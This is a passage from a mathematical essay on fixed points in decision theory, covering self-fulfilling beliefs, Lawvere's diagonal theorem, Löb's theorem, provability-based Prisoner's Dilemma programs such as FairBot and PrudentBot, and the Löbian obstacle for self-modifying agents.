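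An intermediate belief can be worth more than certainty when something else responds to the belief. Let x be the probability that the traveller avoiding Death assigns to going to Aleppo, and let her feet respond to x as the motor does. The trip is free this time, but survival is still worth 10 and Death still matches her probabilities. At a fixed point, she and Death go to different cities with probability 2x(1 − x), so the belief is worth 20x(1 − x). That is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but 5 at x = 1/2, so under FixDT she should believe 1/2.

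Her belief is harder to hold than the robot's. Close to a fixed point, applying f multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f, which here is

f′(x) = 6x − 6x².

If the slope is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks each time, so the fixed point attracts nearby beliefs. A slope above 1 or below −1 makes the error grow, so the fixed point repels them. The slope is 0 at both 0 and 1, and 3/2 at 1/2. Repeatedly applying f to 0.9 gives 0.972 and then 0.998. Applying it to 0.51 gives 0.515, 0.522 and 0.534, and the values eventually approach 1.

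The same pattern holds for the newspaper whose forecasts affect a bank run. The slope of its response is 0.4 at the 10 per cent forecast, 1.225 at 60 per cent and 0.64 at 90 per cent. Only the 60 per cent forecast repels nearby forecasts, because only its slope is greater than 1.

### Responses that jump

Another of Demski's motors runs exactly when x is above 3/4. Its response f jumps from 0 to 1 there, and its only fixed points are 0 and 1. For discontinuous responses, AlexMennen proposes filling in the jump by adding every point that the graph of f approaches, which allows the response 1 at x = 3/4 as well as 0, and then allowing every mixture of the two. The new map F has F(3/4) = [0, 1] and satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. Since 3/4 is in this interval, it is also a fixed point of F.

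At exactly 3/4 the motor stays off, so the belief is wrong. But it is nearly right if the agent cannot set its own probability precisely. Suppose the belief lands at random within 0.01 of the value the agent aims for, and the agent can't tell where. The agent can aim slightly above 3/4, so that the belief passes the threshold and the motor runs about three times in four. If the traveller's feet worked this way, a belief of 3/4 would be worth about 3.75 to her and both exact fixed points would be worth 0, so the approximate solution would be her best option.

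### Learning which beliefs have effects

All of this assumes that the agent knows f. Demski doubts that an agent could learn it in general, though he presents his argument only as a sketch. The agent observes whether the motor ran, not f(x) itself. It can observe this only at the belief it holds, which must be a fixed point of its current estimate of f.

Suppose the robot divides its confidence between the true response, f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, and a false hypothesis, h(x) = x/2, that moves every belief halfway to 0. It gives more weight to whichever hypothesis predicts better. If the true response has weight w, the robot works with the average

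w f(x) + (1 − w) h(x).

When w is less than 4/5, the only fixed point of this average is 0. So the robot must be sure that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights don't change, and the robot never finds out that it could have started the motor. Demski compares this to a known weakness of markets that choose policies by letting people bet on the results. A trader can bet so heavily against a policy that nobody tries it, and then gets the money back because nothing tested the bet.

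Demski expects repelling fixed points to be the hardest to learn. When the robot's belief is 0.9, the motor runs with probability 0.972, so the evidence favours hypotheses that push the belief towards 1. When the belief is 0.51, the motor runs with probability 0.515, so the evidence favours hypotheses that push the belief further from 1/2. An agent might therefore learn only the attracting fixed points, and these can be the bad ones, as they are for the traveller, for whom they mean certain death.

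One reader replied that hypotheses which correctly describe a repelling point should still out-predict the others once the agent is close to it. The robot's two hypotheses support this reply. If w starts at 0.9, the average has a fixed point near 0.56, where the motor's probability of running is 0.60 under the true response and 0.28 under the false one. The true response gains weight, and the fixed point moves towards 1/2. So the repulsion stops the agent from learning a crude hypothesis, such as that the motor runs half the time, but the agent can still learn a correct account of how the motor responds, though only if it gives that account enough weight at the outset.

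Another reply described a case in which an agent learns what it controls. Put in terms of lamps, the agent watches two of them, each of which shows red or green. Its beliefs control one lamp and a fair coin controls the other, but it does not know which is which. If it expects red with probability x, the lamp it controls shows red with probability

1/2 + (1/2)∛(2x − 1).

If the agent thinks it equally likely to control either lamp, it can expect red from each with a probability of about 0.68. This is a fixed point, because red would have probability 0.85 on the lamp the agent controls and 0.5 on the other, and the average is about 0.68. When the agent adopts this belief, one lamp shows red far more often than the other, and the agent soon learns which one it controls. If the rule used a cube instead of a cube root, the only fixed point would be 1/2, so the agent would have no other self-fulfilling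 belief to choose.

A designer could make good outcomes easier to learn by building a motor that shifts the robot's probabilities towards success before acting on them. Demski objects that the motor would need information about which outcomes are good, and so might as well make the decision itself. Alternatively, the agent could bias its own beliefs towards success. Demski compares this to a news network that reports 10 per cent fewer bank runs than it expects, to try to prevent some. The reported numbers are no longer really probabilities, and viewers who notice can correct for the bias.

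A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without any model of its own influence. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system whose forecasts affect the world. A stop-gradient is a training technique that treats the outcome as if the forecast had no effect on it. If the penalty is the squared error, each training step moves the forecast x towards f(x). In the robot's motor example, small steps lead to 0 from any start below 1/2 and to 1 from any start above it, regardless of which is better for the robot.

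### Searching for a fixed point or deliberating towards one

Skyrms's deliberating agent changes its beliefs a little at a time, whereas an agent that follows FixDT needs a procedure for finding the fixed points and comparing them. Demski thinks it helps to separate finding the fixed points from choosing among them, because every candidate is already accurate and the agent can choose on utility alone. Applying f repeatedly is guaranteed to lead to a fixed point if the absolute value of f's slope always stays below some constant less than 1, but then f has only one fixed point and the agent has no choice to make.

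Whether a fixed point attracts nearby beliefs depends on how those beliefs are revised as well as on the decision problem. If the trip to Aleppo is free, a cautious traveller who follows Skyrms's rule will find her belief that she will go there approaching 1/2 from either side. If instead her chance of going is always further from 1/2 than her belief, as with the motor, her belief moves away from 1/2 unless it starts there.

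The two theories can also recommend different acts. Suppose that in the small version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's act follows its belief about what it will do, so that every such belief is a fixed point. The best of these beliefs is certainty that it will take one box, so FixDT recommends taking one box, while Skyrms's rule leads to taking both.

The example also counts against AlexMennen's claim that if one player always gives the best response, and the other knows this and picks its best fixed point, the result will be the Nash equilibrium that is best for the second player. Suppose the predictor is a player who earns a point for each correct forecast. The agent takes one box and the predictor foresees it, but this is not a Nash equilibrium, because the agent could gain 5 by switching to both boxes while the forecast stayed the same. AlexMennen finds it unclear what will happen if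 both players choose fixed points, since each would have to know how the other would respond to a change.

### Should payoff influence belief?

Under FixDT, an agent's utilities help determine what it believes, which conflicts with the view that belief should follow evidence alone. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explored a related conflict in which the goal is accuracy rather than ordinary utility. In her case *Leap*, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will, so every credence he might adopt is a fixed point. Greaves adapted Arntzenius's theory to the choice of credences, and her version permits any credence in *Leap*. Under FixDT, Bob should be certain of success if he would rather reach the other side.

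Oesterheld and colleagues find that when there are several fixed points, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy will still prefer some to others. A proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. When the report does affect it, the score also depends on which fixed point the forecaster reports. The expected score of an accurate forecast is a convex function of its probability, so the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore never favour the 60 per cent forecast of a bank run. Under squared error, the expected penalty for an accurate forecast x is x(1 − x), which is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so the newspaper would be indifferent between those two. The problem disappears if the response always changes by less than the forecast does.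 There is then only one fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to it.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, call another of Greaves's cases the most vexing. In it, the pursuit of accuracy seems to recommend denying the obvious. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, in a nearby summerhouse, can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her expected squared error is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. If she instead has credence 0 in the child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her total error is then 1, all of it from the child she can see. Greaves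 concludes that choosing beliefs for their results does not match the intuitive notion of epistemic rationality.

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's cases conflate the act of coming to hold a belief with the state of holding it. An act is good if it causes what the agent wants, while a belief is good if it fits the world. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. On this account, denying that the child is there may be Emily's best act if accuracy is all she wants, but it would leave her in an irrational state, because she would know that another set of credences was more accurate than her own.

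FixDT also requires Emily to believe what she sees. The child is there whatever she believes, so f always returns 1 for that proposition, and the only fixed point assigns credence 1 to the child and 1/2 to each of the others. Utility affects belief only in cases such as *Leap*, where more than one belief would be accurate once the agent held it. In Konek and Levinstein's terms, the fit between belief and world determines which beliefs are candidates, and choosing one of them is an act that Bob may judge by its effects. He may not be able to carry out this act. If he lost his nerve on his last ten attempts, he has good evidence that he will lose it again, but under FixDT that evidence carries no weight as long as confidence is also a fixed point.

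## Diagonal arguments and programs that reason about each other

Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, but a program that must return one of two acts has no intermediate outputs, and a proof either exists or doesn't. For programs and proofs, fixed points come from diagonal arguments. Cantor used one for infinite sets, and Gödel for arithmetic. In 1969 William Lawvere published the theorem that states their common pattern.

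### A table that lists every function

Take two sets, A and B, and a table with one row and one column for each member of A. Every cell holds a member of B, and E(a, x) is the entry in row a and column x. Row a then describes a function from A to B, the one that sends x to E(a, x). Lawvere's theorem states that if every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function g from B to itself has a fixed point. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a proof that takes four steps:

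1. Read off the diagonal entries E(x, x), where the row and the column have the same label.
2. Apply g to each of them. The result is another function from A to B, h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
3. Find a row a that lists h. By assumption there is one, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
4. Look at the cell where this row meets the diagonal. There x = a, so E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So g leaves E(a, a) unchanged, and E(a, a) is the fixed point.

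The same steps can prove that a table is impossible. If some g has no fixed point, then no table can list every function from A to B, and step 2 produces a function that is missing. Let B be {0, 1}, let g swap 0 and 1, and take this table:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, and swapping 0s and 1s gives the function 1, 0, 1, which differs from row 0 in the first column, from row 1 in the second and from row 2 in the third. Adding it as a fourth row would also add a fourth column, and swapping the longer diagonal would yield another missing function. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) describes the diagonal argument as the contrapositive of the fixed-point theorem.

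For ordinary sets, the theorem is useful only for proving impossibility. If B has two or more members, some function on B has no fixed point, so no table can be complete. The theorem yields interesting fixed points only when the permitted functions are restricted to exclude those without fixed points. Higuchi works through an example in which A and B are both the collection of all sets of natural numbers. A permitted function takes a set of numbers and returns a set of numbers. Each number in the output must depend on only finitely many numbers in the input, and enlarging the input must never remove a number from the output. Any such function amounts to a list of instructions of the form "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". Each instruction has a code number, so the list is a set of numbers and can label a row. The table therefore lists every permitted function, and each of them has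 a fixed point. The function that replaces a set with its complement has no fixed point, but it isn't permitted because enlarging the input removes numbers from the output.

### The theorem for categories

Lawvere stated his theorem for categories, which makes such restrictions part of the setting. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end compose, with v∘u meaning "first u, then v", and each object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. Sets with all functions form a category, and so do topological spaces with only the continuous functions. The theorem needs a few more terms:

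- A terminal object, written 1, receives exactly one arrow from every object. In sets it is any set with one member.
- A point of A is an arrow from 1 to A. In sets this amounts to picking a member of A.
- The product A × A is an object of pairs. Any two arrows u and v from X to A combine into exactly one arrow ⟨u, v⟩ from X to A × A with u and v as its two components.
- The diagonal Δ is the arrow from A to A × A that pairs the identity with itself, so that Δ∘a = ⟨a, a⟩ for every point a.

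An arrow E from A × A to B is weakly point surjective if, for every arrow h from A to B, some point a of A satisfies E∘⟨a, x⟩ = h∘x for all points x of A. This is the condition that the table lists every function, except that a row has to agree with h only at points. In some categories, two different arrows can agree at every point.

The theorem now states that if E is weakly point surjective, then for every arrow g from B to B there is a point b of B with g∘b = b. For the proof, let d = E∘Δ and h = g∘d, choose a point a that represents h, and let b = d∘a. Then

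b = E∘Δ∘a = E∘⟨a, a⟩ = h∘a = g∘d∘a = g∘b.

Lawvere assumed a cartesian closed category, where the arrows from A to B are the points of an object B^A, and the table becomes an arrow from A to B^A. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) points out that the proof uses only finite products. Roberts weakens the assumptions further and obtains some diagonal arguments that Lawvere's version does not cover.

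### Cantor's theorem, the diagonal lemma and programs that print themselves

Cantor's theorem states that no function from a set A to its subsets reaches every subset of A. Suppose a function q did. Let E(a, x) be 1 if x belongs to the subset q(a), and 0 otherwise. Each function from A to {0, 1} picks out a subset of A, so it would equal E(a, x) for some fixed a. This would hold for the function 1 − E(x, x), and setting x = a would give E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a). That is impossible, because swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives many other results from the same scheme.

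The diagonal lemma gives arithmetic sentences that refer to themselves. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. Gödel gave each of its formulas a code number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers. Write ⌜G⌝ for the code of G. The lemma states that for any property α that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence G such that

PA ⊢ G ↔ α(⌜G⌝),

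where "PA ⊢" means that PA proves what follows.

In the table behind the lemma, row n is the formula with code n, and its entry in column m is the sentence that results from putting m into that formula. The function g turns a sentence S into the sentence α(⌜S⌝). Applying g to the diagonal entry in row n gives the sentence that α holds of that entry's code. Substitution is computable, so arithmetic can express this as a single formula β(n), with some code e. Putting e into β gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to α applied to G's own code. The proof uses only the row for β, so it doesn't matter that the table is incomplete. Higuchi stresses that Lawvere's theorem doesn't provide the coding, and that the two sides of the equivalence are different strings of symbols.

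If α means "is not provable in PA", the fixed point G that the lemma supplies is Gödel's sentence, which PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. If arithmetic could express "is not true", the lemma would supply a sentence that was true exactly when it was not true. Arithmetic therefore cannot express that property, so it cannot define its own truth, as Alfred Tarski showed.

For programs, the corresponding result is Kleene's recursion theorem. Let f be a computable function that turns any program into a program. The theorem states that some program e behaves exactly like f(e). To prove this, let q(x) be the program that runs x on x's own code and, if this outputs a program, behaves like that program. We can write the code of q(x) without running it, so some program b computes f(q(x)) from x. Let e = q(b). When e runs, it runs b on b's own code, gets f(q(b)), which is f(e), and behaves like f(e).

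The theorem implies that some program prints its own code. Let f(e) be the program that prints e. By the theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so it prints e. In practice, such a program contains a template with a gap and prints the template with the gap filled by a quoted copy of the template.

The recursion theorem also implies that no forecaster that always halts can correctly predict, for every program that goes left or right, which it will do. A contrary program can obtain its own code, run the forecaster on it and do the opposite of the prediction. This program is the contrary agent whose belief must be 0 or 1, except that a computation now supplies its belief.

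### Löb's theorem

Let □φ be the arithmetic sentence that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem states:

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The implication □φ → φ means that φ is true if PA can prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this implication only if it can also prove φ. If φ is a contradiction, the implication amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so the theorem includes Gödel's result that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

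The proof relies on the diagonal lemma and three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. PA proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ, and that □φ implies □□φ.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. We argue inside PA. If □ψ holds, then so does □(□ψ → φ), and therefore □□ψ implies □φ. The third condition gives □□ψ, so □φ holds. Thus PA proves that □ψ implies □φ. By assumption, PA also proves that □φ implies φ, so it proves □ψ → φ, and hence the equivalent sentence ψ. By the first condition PA then proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

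If a sentence H is equivalent in PA to its own provability (H ↔ □H), then PA proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. H is therefore true and provable, although the equivalence alone would also allow it to be false and unprovable. FixDT would have the agent choose between two such self-consistent answers, but here Löb's theorem rules one out.

### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round without communication.

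The game changes if each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting. Several economists and computer scientists independently described CliqueBot, a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But if one copy has an added comment, both defect.

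*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. Its FairBot program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only truths, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

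Suppose that two FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages, play each other. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates and B the sentence that the second does. Their code gives a pair of equations:

A ↔ □B,

B ↔ □A.

It is tempting to think that each program waits for a proof about the other and that both end up defecting. Critch reports that he put this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them either gave the wrong answer or supported the right one with an invalid argument. The proof of cooperation, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, is short. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves A and it proves B. By the equations, both B and A follow. PA can verify this reasoning, so

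PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B),

and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

This argument doesn't use the payoffs. The programs reach the better outcome because each looks for a proof of cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. Each defects exactly when there is a proof that the other does, so the same argument proves mutual defection.

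Critch compares the match to Newcomb's problem. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so causal reasoning suggests that either FairBot would do better by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program defects against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it, so the outcome that makes defecting attractive cannot occur. A player choosing which program to submit therefore has no reason to replace FairBot. The reply does not settle what a causal decision theorist should say about an agent that is already running and regards the other printout as fixed.

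### PrudentBot and the modal fixed-point theorem

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues design PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

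The second condition needs the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system would prove everything and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so FairBot passes PrudentBot's test. The match then reduces to the same pair of equations as for two FairBots, and both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, is unexploitable and defects against CooperateBot.

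FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. The act of a modal agent depends only on whether certain statements are provable, and these statements concern what its opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's turns any match into an equation

p ↔ φ(p),

in which every p inside φ stands within the scope of a □. The modal fixed-point theorem, a standard result of provability logic, states that such an equation has a solution that doesn't mention p. A companion theorem states that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Brouwer's theorem offers no such uniqueness.

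The solution can be computed level by level, starting from 0. At each level, □χ counts as true if χ is true at all lower levels. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so every □χ is true. Every reference to an agent's act stands inside a □, so its value at one level depends only on levels that have already been worked out. The formula is finite, so after finitely many levels the values stop changing, and the final value is the agent's act. Writing ⊥ for a contradiction, the calculation for four matches runs as follows, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

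| Match | Condition for the first agent to cooperate | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | □B, where B ↔ □A | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | □B, where B ↔ □A | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |

So a computer can decide the outcome of any match between two modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that does this. FairBot, taken literally, does not always halt, because it would search for a proof forever against DefectBot.

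PrudentBot needs its test against a third party because a modal agent whose action depends only on how its opponent acts toward it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so the agent must act the same way toward both.

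No modal agent does best against every opponent. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So for any modal agent that acts differently from PrudentBot, some opponent cooperates with that agent and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expect such opponents to be rare in practice, but they found no definition of optimality that captures this.

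### An agent that does the opposite

Without the □, such an equation may have no solution. OppositeBot, for example, is supposed to do the opposite of what its opponent does, whether or not anyone can prove what that is. If OppositeBot plays itself, the equation is p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution. Lawvere's theorem shows that this difficulty is general. Let A be a set of agents, let B be {C, D}, and let E(a, x) be the act that a takes against x. Swapping C and D has no fixed point, so there is a way of responding to opponents that no agent in A follows. One example is to do the opposite of what each opponent does against a copy of itself.

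If OppositeBot instead cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, the contradiction disappears, but the agent no longer reliably does the opposite of its opponent. Let N be the sentence that this agent cooperates with FairBot, and F the sentence that FairBot cooperates with it. Then N ↔ □¬F and F ↔ □N. N is true at level 0 and false from level 1, while F is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2, so both agents defect. FairBot's defection should make its opponent cooperate, but PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, so the opponent does not respond to it. Provability logic makes every match well defined by letting agents miss some truths about each other. A probabilistic FairBot that matches its opponent's chance of cooperating avoids this gap but requires continuity again.

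### Proofs of limited length

Critch adapts these results to programs that halt. FairBot_k searches only through proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none that its opponent cooperates. Write □_k φ for the sentence that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about each number k and a computable function f. If the proof system proves

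□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, as long as f grows fast enough. Merely writing the number k takes about log k symbols, so f has to outgrow log k. It must also allow for the extra length that the system needs to verify its own proofs, which Critch expects to be modest. Setting f(k) = k and letting p(k) be the statement that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, he concludes that they do so for all sufficiently large k.

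The two programs need not be alike. Critch calls an agent G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The proof can be up to k plus an amount G that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once each agent's k is large enough.

The result shows that cooperation is possible when the search length is large enough, but it does not give an explicit threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding one as an open problem. This would require choosing a particular proof system, checking that it meets a growth condition in Critch's theorem, and calculating the threshold for that system.

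Duclaux and colleagues take part of this step. They use one concrete system, PA with two extra symbols for the acts, and verify their theorems in the proof assistant Lean. They also determine the outcome of a match that Critch and others had left open, between the bounded FairBot and the bounded CupodBot with the same limit k. Their axioms treat the two acts symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof yields another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot's code into CupodBot's. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof of the swapped statement, that FairBot defects, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates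 for every k.

Failed searches are harder to reason about. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which looks for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. A search limited to k symbols can therefore fail even when no proof of that length shows that it failed.

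PrudentBot depends on proofs of this kind because it must prove that its opponent's search against DefectBot fails. With unlimited proofs it could use PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues note that bounded programs can only be given a larger search limit. The same problem leaves the outcomes of some matches unknown. For example, one opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot and cooperates if the search fails. It cooperates with FairBot_k, but nobody knows whether FairBot_k can prove this within k symbols. This is related to the open question of how long a proof must be to show that the system has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. A known lower bound is n raised to some positive power, but whether about n symbols are enough is unknown.

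### Why an agent cannot trust its successor's proofs

Löb's theorem lets FairBot act on a proof about a program that reasons as it does. It also prevents an agent from approving in advance all the proofs that such a program might find. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff and introduces "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve building very similar agents, which can then do the same. The paper calls the difficulty these agents face the "Löbian obstacle".

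Suppose an agent performs an act only if PA proves that the act is safe, and that it wants to build a successor with the same rule. Let S(b) be the statement that the act b is safe. The agent can prove that the successor will do b only if □S(b). To conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe, it also needs

□S(b) → S(b)

for every act b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only for acts that it already proves safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the general conclusion that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The agent would have to find every safety proof in advance, and then it would gain little by delegating. The obstacle remains even if the successor is the agent itself tomorrow, with nothing changed.

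The agent could not simply adopt □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, with □ covering the enlarged system too, because Löb's theorem would then let that system prove any φ, including a contradiction. If □ covers only the old system, the addition is safe, but then the agent trusts a successor that lacks the new axiom, and that successor can in turn trust only something weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting a successor's judgement about one particular act from the harder task of giving it general permission. It describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can justify activating the next, without their deductive power falling below a fixed level. The obstacle therefore rules out the most natural chain of trust, in which all the agents use the same axioms and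 trust each other's proofs for that reason, but it does not rule out every chain.

The same argument affects standard logics of knowledge and belief. Many of these assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that an agent never believes a contradiction, and that the agent also knows or believes these principles. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several of the most common such logics, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. For example, if □ means belief, a logic with the principle that the agent does not believe ⊥ contains □⊥ → ⊥, and ⊥ then follows by Löb's theorem. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid this derivation, so modellers who want to keep self-reference have to give up some familiar assumption about knowledge or belief.

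Another response is to replace proof with degrees of confidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a method which estimates quantities from heuristic arguments could trust its own future estimates, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents that reason probabilistically avoid the obstacle, although he did not show that they would approve successors like themselves. They sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent must still assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and the diagonal lemma can produce a sentence that is true exactly when the agent assigns it a probability below 1/2.

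## Probabilities that describe themselves

An agent can reason about its own beliefs only if it has a language that describes them, and no language can describe itself perfectly. Suppose a theory includes basic arithmetic. A truth predicate for the theory would be a formula True(x) that satisfies

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. Tarski's theorem states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove all these equivalences. The obstacle is the diagonal lemma's sentence λ, which is provably equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝).

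Weakening the full equivalence does not help much. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) recalls two weaker principles from the literature on truth. Factivity is the axiom True(⌜φ⌝) → φ, and necessitation is the rule that lets us infer True(⌜φ⌝) from a proof of φ. By factivity, True(⌜λ⌝) implies λ, which in turn implies ¬True(⌜λ⌝). So the theory proves ¬True(⌜λ⌝), and hence λ. Necessitation then gives True(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. Theories of truth that allow self-reference must therefore give up one of the two principles.

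The same limit applies to any probability function that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If arithmetic could define such a function, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, whose 1982 framework uses these functions, proposed to count a function as definable if its values on simple empirical sentences are definable, since those values determine all the others. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) object in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language that was the reason for including arithmetic.

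### Replacing truth with probability

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz keep the rich language and make the self-description slightly imprecise. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to each sentence φ, and its language has an extra symbol, Prob, meant to stand for P. The language can express "Prob(⌜φ⌝) < 1/2", so the system must assign a probability to that sentence too.

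The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). They also have to satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

A system that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within any narrower interval around 0.7, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. The result came from a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced the paper, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

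Let G be a sentence equivalent to Prob(⌜G⌝) < 1/2, and let q = P(G). If q is below 1/2, the reflection principle makes the system assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. That statement is equivalent to G, so q would have to be 1. If q is above 1/2, the system assigns probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) > 1/2, which implies that G is false, so q would have to be 0. This leaves only q = 1/2. In that case, the principle makes the system assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) being in any given open interval around 1/2, such as between 0.49 and 0.51, but it does not determine whether Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2. The system can therefore assign G probability 1/2.

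This escape depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle used ≤ in place of <, a system with q = 1/2 would be certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) was at least 1/2, since 1/2 ≤ q ≤ 1. It would then be certain that G was false, which contradicts q = 1/2 and leaves no possible value of q.

A sentence can also be equivalent to the claim that it is probable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem for such "truth-teller" sentences. Let H be equivalent to Prob(⌜H⌝) > 1/2. Under the reflection principle, P(H) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, the same values as the fixed points of the robot's exaggerating motor. The principle doesn't determine which of these P(H) is, whereas Löb's theorem shows that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable.

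### Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions

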